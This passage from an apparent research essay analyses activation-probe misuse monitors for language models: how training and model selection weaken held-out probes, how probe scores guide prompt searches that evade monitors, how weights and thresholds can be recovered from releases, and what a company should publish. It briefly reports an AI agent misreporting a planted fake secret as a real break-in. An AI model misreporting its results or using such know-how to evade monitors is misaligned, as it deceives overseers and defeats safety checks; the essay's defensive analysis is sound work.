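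The probes in these experiments read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Their failures therefore came from changes in the text, not from changes in how the trained model represents information. A probe that reads the trained model's own activations would be exposed to both kinds of change.

Wehner and Fritz studied a similar problem when they trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer less toxic replies. Either a text classifier or one or more probes decided which replies were less toxic. Afterwards they tested held-out probes and also trained new ones on the changed model:

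| Source of the training signal | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes did worst after training against the text classifier, even though that training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining a probe usually restores its accuracy. Results from their second training method, which penalised high probe scores directly, support this conclusion, as the new probes had AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.973. The table does not support it, because the new probes did slightly or considerably worse than the held-out ones in every row. Each result comes from a single run, so neither pattern is secure.

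An outside attacker's search changes only the text of requests, whereas training changes the model's weights and can cause failures that affect every user's conversations. The model and its monitors stay the same during an outside search, so it finds particular requests that a monitor misses without making the monitor worse on other users' requests. The training experiments therefore do not show how often a request that gets past one monitor also gets past another. The carry-over measurement is a more direct way to find out.

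Developers can also make a held-out monitor less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose which version of a model to release. If they release the best-scoring of ten equally safe versions, that version scored best because of errors in the monitor, and it appears about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Developers could avoid this by choosing a version with one held-out monitor and evaluating it with another. They would then have to build and protect twice as many independent monitors, and the training experiments suggest that even one is hard to guarantee.

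### A test for the defender

A developer can measure the effect of a defence on a harmless task that has the same structure as the real one. One such task is finding prompts that lead a model to write a correct chess puzzle. A chess program checks whether each puzzle is correct, while a probe trained to predict the result gives a quick score. The developer should build this probe the same way as the misuse probe, then apply the proposed defence to it.

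The comparison needs a search without any score, a search with the ordinary probe and a search with the defended probe, all with the same number of true checks. The developer can then calculate

guidance removed = (result with ordinary probe − result with defended probe) ÷ (result with ordinary probe − result without a score)

Suppose that, after 200 true checks, the best wording in each search produces correct puzzles at these rates:

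| Search | Correct puzzles | Guidance removed |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 40% | 100% |
| Ordinary probe | 70% | 0% |
| Defended probe | 55% | 50% |
| Defended probe, with a search adapted to the defence | 66% | 13% |

The last row matters most, given what happened to the trapdoors and to the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. The people who design the adapted search should know how the defence works but should not have built it. The developer also has to repeat each search, because results can vary between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 percentage points, 20 runs of each search give a standard error of about 3 points for a difference, so the remaining 4-point advantage over the ordinary probe could easily be chance.

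A developer who tests decoys should count real successes separately from those the search reports. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this distinction when evaluating decoys against AI agents that break into software. One agent reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had no working way into the system. An evaluation that relied on the agent's own reports would have counted these as successful attacks.

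The developer should report the lost detection accuracy alongside the guidance removed, measured on the real misuse probe at a fixed false-alarm rate. A defence that removes 13% of the guidance may not be worthwhile if it lowers the share of harmful texts caught from 75% to 71%. Plain random noise is a useful comparison because it can also reduce both guidance and detection. If noise that lowers detection by the same four percentage points removes as much guidance from an adapted search, the more complicated defence adds nothing.

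## Which parts of a probe to publish

A developer who has measured how well a probe guides a search still has to decide what to tell other people about it. A release can contain any of six things:

- the method, meaning the probe's design and training procedure
- the training data, meaning the labelled examples
- the weights, which are the numbers w and b in a linear probe
- the threshold above which the monitor raises a flag
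- live scores, the numbers that the probe returns on real requests
- evaluation results, such as the share of attacks missed and of harmless requests flagged

The risk of releasing each part of a probe depends on how much that part adds to what a capable person could already build from public material.

### What each release adds

In this table, a defender is anyone outside the company who builds, buys or checks monitors.

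| Release | Open model: attacker | Open model: defender | Closed model: attacker | Closed model: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Little, as standard recipes are public | Can build a similar probe and test the design | Little without activations | Can copy the design for another model |
| Training data | Can train nearly the same probe | Can find wrong labels and train other monitors | Can train a substitute that needs only text | Can find wrong labels and train other monitors |
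| Weights | Can compute exact scores in private | Can run the probe without training one | Almost nothing without activations | Almost nothing without activations |
| Threshold | With the weights, shows which texts the probe flags | Can reproduce the error rates | Almost nothing without scores | Almost nothing without scores |
| Live scores | Little if the weights are public, much if they are not | Can set stricter limits for one product | A graded answer to each request | Can set stricter limits for one product |
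| Evaluation results | Shows which kinds of attack the probe misses | Shows where to add a second monitor | Shows which kinds of attack the probe misses | May be the only evidence that the monitor works |

Publishing one part of a probe can reveal another. On an open model, anyone with the method and the training data can refit a linear probe and get practically the same weights. The weights and a published false-alarm rate can reveal the threshold. For example, if a probe flags 0.1% of a public collection of 10,000 conversations, its threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Exact live scores can also reveal the weights, since a linear probe on activations of 5,120 numbers has only 5,121 unknowns to solve for. A publisher therefore has to judge each new release together with everything already public.

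### What companies and researchers have released

Anthropic and Google both described their methods in detail but kept the probes private. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the formula Anthropic used to train its probe, the 16-token window over which it averaged scores during training, and the weights that combine the probe with a second monitor. It describes the training data but doesn't include the data, the probe's weights, or the production thresholds. Anthropic's summary for general readers leaves out most of the technical settings but keeps the main results.

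Kramár and colleagues published designs, pseudocode and training settings for Google's probes. They also gave the size of the training set (3,175 examples) and the rule for choosing a threshold, but not the examples, the weights or the live thresholds. They marked the instructions for their automated attacker as "not released".

Tsatsos could release much more because the study used public prompts and open-weight models. Its code and result files are public, and anyone can refit the probes.

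In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside the software that serves a model to users. A probe can stop a request before the model writes the next token, or record its output without slowing the answer. The library contains no trained probes, so each operator has to supply one.

| Release | Anthropic | Google | Tsatsos | Undercurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
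| Method | Design and main training settings | Designs, pseudocode and training settings | Complete, with code | Software and a training example |
| Training data | Description only | Description and size | Public prompts | None |
| Weights | No | No | Anyone can refit them | None |
| Threshold | Target refusal rate in experiments | Rule for choosing it | Anyone can refit it | Each operator chooses |
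| Live scores | No | No | No live service | Available to the operator |
| Evaluation results | Attack campaigns and refusal rates | Error rates on nine test sets | Full result files | Speed measurements |

The Undercurrent library probably adds little for an attacker. Khatri notes that researchers already had several tools for reading activations offline, which is all that a private search on an open model needs. Undercurrent adds a connection to a live service, which mainly defenders need. Operators do have to protect the logs, because an attacker could use a large collection of prompts and their scores to train a copy of the probe. By default, the library removes prompt text from the logs it sends over the web.

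### An open model

Anyone can train a harmfulness probe for an open-weight model. Tsatsos needed 450 public prompts and a standard fitting routine with its usual settings, so publishing the probe's weights would save another researcher very little work.

A company's probe may be much better than one trained on public data. Suppose its score has a correlation of 0.7 with what a searcher wants, and the searcher takes the best of 100 candidates. By the screening formula, the gain is 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76 standard deviations. Without the release, the searcher would have to use a substitute and score more candidates to do as well:

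| Substitute's correlation | Gain from 100 scores | Scores needed for a gain of 1.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.63 | About 175 |
| 0.55 | 1.38 | About 850 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | About 100,000 |

In the top row, the release means the searcher has 75 fewer candidates to score, a trivial saving on an open model. In the bottom row, it reduces the work a thousandfold. The formula assumes Gaussian errors. If a substitute's errors have heavy tails, scoring 100,000 candidates might fail altogether, and the release would help the searcher even more.

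Which row applies depends largely on the training data. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attack prompts that make up most of Google's training set. Anthropic trained its probe on about a quarter of the available data and found that more did not help. Both cases suggest the quality of the labels can matter more than their number. An outsider may therefore need little data to train a good substitute, and a leak of a few thousand expertly labelled prompts could give away most of a probe's advantage.

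The effect of releasing a probe also depends on who is searching. A release saves an expert some work, but it may give someone who could not train a probe a score to guide their search. That person would still have to run the model and judge its answers.

### A closed model

When the model is closed, publishing a probe's training data can reveal more than publishing the probe's weights, because anyone can use the data to train a text classifier, or to train another probe on an open-weight model.

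In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) used open-weight models in this way for defence. Teams that use closed coding agents can't read the agents' activations, but they can run an open model over the code the agents write. Wiryadi trained a linear probe on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, then tested it on real vulnerabilities of types not in the training data. For vulnerabilities fixed by changing one function, the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the repaired one in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

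This is a weak signal, but the two versions of a function are often nearly identical, and a search mostly has to compare versions that are this similar. Wiryadi's result doesn't show how well such a probe would predict the score of a closed company's monitor. That would depend on how similar their training data were.

Suppose a text classifier has a correlation of 0.4 with the searcher's aim when trained on public prompts and 0.56 when trained on the company's data. With 100 candidates, the company's data adds 0.16 × 2.51 = 0.40 standard deviations to the searcher's gain, while the weights add nothing.

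Publishing the training data can do harm in other ways too. The labels show where the company draws the line between acceptable and forbidden requests, gaps in the data can show which topics or languages the company overlooked, and some examples may be dangerous in themselves.

Withholding the training data protects less if outsiders can generate similar data. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers paper describes generating training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Someone with comparable rules and a capable language model could produce comparable examples, so a company that publishes detailed rules partly reveals its training data.

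The probe's weights could become useful to an adversary if someone later stole the closed model or the company released it. This risk may be small, but there is little reason to take it, because hardly anyone outside the company can use the weights until then.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

A classic argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which its users can easily change, has to stay secret.

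For a probe, the principle supports publishing the method. A company should assume that attackers know what kind of probe it uses, and should test its monitors against people who have that knowledge. A system that depends on keeping its design secret is not very secure, and publishing the method gives outsiders a chance to find weaknesses early.

The difficulty is that a probe has no good equivalent of a key. The weights are the obvious candidate, but they differ from a key in three ways:

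- A cipher key is random, while a probe's weights follow from its data and model.
- A nearly correct key to a good cipher yields gibberish, but a nearly correct probe yields nearly correct scores. If activations vary equally in every direction, two linear probes whose weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9 produce scores with a correlation of 0.9.
- Changing a key takes moments, while replacing a probe takes much longer.

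These differences weaken the case for publishing everything except the weights, because outsiders can use the data to recover them. They also weaken the case for relying on secrecy, because an outsider may be able to approximate the weights without any leak. A company can reasonably keep the weights and data private as an extra obstacle, as long as the whole system would still work if they were exposed.

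### Scrutiny and reuse

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) sets out the general case for publishing research on the inner workings of neural networks. More people can build on published work and find its mistakes, and researchers take more care when they know that others will read it.

Publishing methods lets others find mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared.

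In Google's paper, Kramár and colleagues repeated some of their tests on an open-weight model, Gemma 2 9B, with public data. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear method, reached roughly 0.95. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. If the same settings weakened the linear probes in the main experiments, those experiments exaggerate the advantage of the newer designs. Readers can suspect this only because the paper includes the public comparison.

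Much of this scrutiny doesn't require the deployed weights or the private data, so a company can invite it by publishing its method, its results and a version of the experiment that uses public material. But finding faults in the live system requires access to that system. While developing and testing its classifiers, Anthropic found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifier itself was sound.

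Outside researchers also need evidence from live systems to choose what to work on. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says external researchers are building evaluations "somewhat blind" to what the large companies already know. It asks companies to share evidence about how well their monitoring works at scale. Publishing overall error rates would meet much of this need without giving attackers individual examples of what a monitor misses.

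The case for sharing the probe itself is stronger for smaller developers. A company that serves an open-weight model may not be able to afford experts to label attacks, and a published probe or dataset could help protect its users. But services that use the same probe make the same mistakes, so an attack that gets past one may get past all of them. Publishing the data instead of the probe's weights does not solve this unless each developer adds its own examples.

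### What publication takes away

One reason to withhold a probe is that releasing it reduces the searching an attacker has to do on an open model. A capable attacker could train a substitute, but that defeats this argument only if the substitute would be nearly as good.

A probe can help an attacker without making any model more powerful. Hobbhahn and Chan judged that detection techniques such as probing carry less risk than more fundamental research, but their main concern was that a better understanding of neural networks would help developers build more powerful ones. Their judgement therefore doesn't settle whether a probe is safe to publish.

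One reply to Hobbhahn and Chan argues that researchers should withhold work when they have a specific reason to expect harm, not out of general caution about interpretability. The successful prompt search by Collu and colleagues is a specific reason to withhold anything that gives someone a working probe score, such as the probe's weights or training data. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a general description of the method.

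Hobbhahn and Chan also warn of "leaking the alignment test set", since developers could train their models against a published detector. The usual answer is to publish one detector and withhold another, although training against the published one can weaken the withheld one too.

Publication is also hard to reverse. If a company learns that its published probe is helping attackers, it can replace the probe but cannot recall the copies. Generating training data from written rules makes replacement faster, and in its original paper, Anthropic presents this as a way to keep up with new threats. But replacing a probe quickly helps little if the new one misses the same attacks.

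A record of harmless releases is not very reassuring. Even if each release independently had a 45% chance of causing harm, there would be a 5% chance that five in a row caused none. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* makes a related point about research that might speed up AI development. The commenter knows of no lasting advance credited to interpretability, but argues that this does not justify publishing everything, because a single exception could have a very large effect.

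In response to Hobbhahn and Chan, Nate Soares favoured a large community that shares its research internally and keeps it from everyone else. This would protect a probe better than open publication, but it could exclude the small developers who most need one. Neel Nanda, who also responded and later co-authored Google's paper on its Gemini probes, opposed secrecy and thought most research too harmful to publish was not worth doing. His view doesn't fit misuse probes well, because a company can protect the public with a probe whose details it never publishes.

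Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to attackers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, suggests that some may keep safety research private to gain a commercial advantage or avoid bad publicity. Its author calls parts of the argument speculative and accepts that companies should withhold details of successful attacks on released models. But outsiders can't easily tell why a company is withholding research, so a company that cites security should let someone independent check its reasons.

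### Middle courses

**Access for auditors.** A company can show its probe to a few trusted outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. The UK's AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI have tested versions of Anthropic's system. Auditors would need the probe's scores, its thresholds and examples of what it misses to check the probe as well as the system's responses. They could then publish error rates and say whether the company's reasons for secrecy are sound. Everyone else would have to trust them, and a few auditors will find fewer problems than a whole research field would.

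Cryptography may reduce the need to trust the publisher. *ServeGuard* (2026) describes a way for a publisher to prove that a released model is free of a known class of attack without disclosing the secret part of the check. A company might one day use a similar method to prove a probe's error rate on an agreed test set. The proof would cover only that test set, and *ServeGuard* warns against treating its certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

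*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), a study of AI agents that coordinate secretly, makes its detector and benchmark public. It shares the strongest attacks and the program that found them only with vetted researchers who accept a use agreement. This split also suits probes on open models when the probe is easy to reproduce but the attacks that evade it are not. If a company's training data makes its probe much better than any public substitute, the company should also withhold the data and the probe's weights.

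**Delayed release.** *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A fixed delay is a poor fit for probes. If a company takes nine months to replace a probe, a six-month delay gives attackers three months to study the version still in use. It would be safer to wait until the probe has been replaced before publishing. Anthropic did something similar when it described two general kinds of successful attack on its earlier classifiers in the paper that introduced the new system.

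**Retired probes.** Publishing an old probe seems harmless, but it may still predict the new one's score. Suppose the new probe's score has a correlation of 0.7 with the searcher's aim, and the best public substitute has a correlation of 0.55. If the old probe is related to the aim only through what it shares with the new one, its correlation with the aim is

correlation between old and new × 0.7

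| Correlation between old and new | Old probe's correlation with the aim | Better than the substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | Barely |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | No |

In this example, the old probe adds little once its correlation with the new one falls below about 0.79. A cautious publisher would wait for an even lower correlation, because a searcher could combine the old probe with the substitute.

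A company can publish its method and keep private a second monitor trained on separate data. Researchers can then test the design on public data, which preserves most of the scientific benefit of openness, while the company keeps an independent check. The company could say that the private monitor exists without describing it. Nobody outside could tell whether it worked, so this approach is most convincing when auditors can examine the monitor.

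### What to measure before publishing

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which measures the reliability of activation probes, describes a planned code release and reports "no direct negative use". That judgement is reasonable without much further study because the work uses public models and data. A company with a probe trained on private data needs to measure how much releasing it would help an adversary.

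The most important one is a comparison with the best available substitute. The company could give a capable team the public data, the same open-weight model and a realistic budget, but no access to its private material. As in the test of a defence, both probes would guide a search on a harmless task such as writing chess puzzles, and the team would need a comparable public dataset for that task. The comparison gives

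guidance already public = (result with substitute − result without a score) ÷ (result with company's probe − result without a score)

Suppose the searches produce correct puzzles 40% of the time without a score, 66% with the substitute and 70% with the company's probe. Then 87% of the improvement from the probe (26 of 30 percentage points) is already publicly available, and releasing the probe would add the other four points. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, each search needs 200 runs to reduce the standard error of that four-point difference to one point.

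For a closed model, the company should compare a substitute trained on public data with one trained on its own data, because outsiders could use the data but not the weights. It should also test the planned releases together, along with anything it or others have already published.

The company also needs to know how quickly it could replace the probe and what share of the attacks the old probe misses would also get past the new one. If replacement would take months and that share is high, the company should be much surer of the benefits before it publishes. It should name the people who would benefit and ask whether a smaller release would serve them. A researcher who wants to check an error rate may need only an auditor's report, while a small developer may need a working probe.

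The answer can change over time. When somebody else publishes a similar dataset or a better open-weight model, the best substitute improves and the company's release adds less. If the company waits, it can repeat the comparison and publish later, but it can't take back a probe it published too early.
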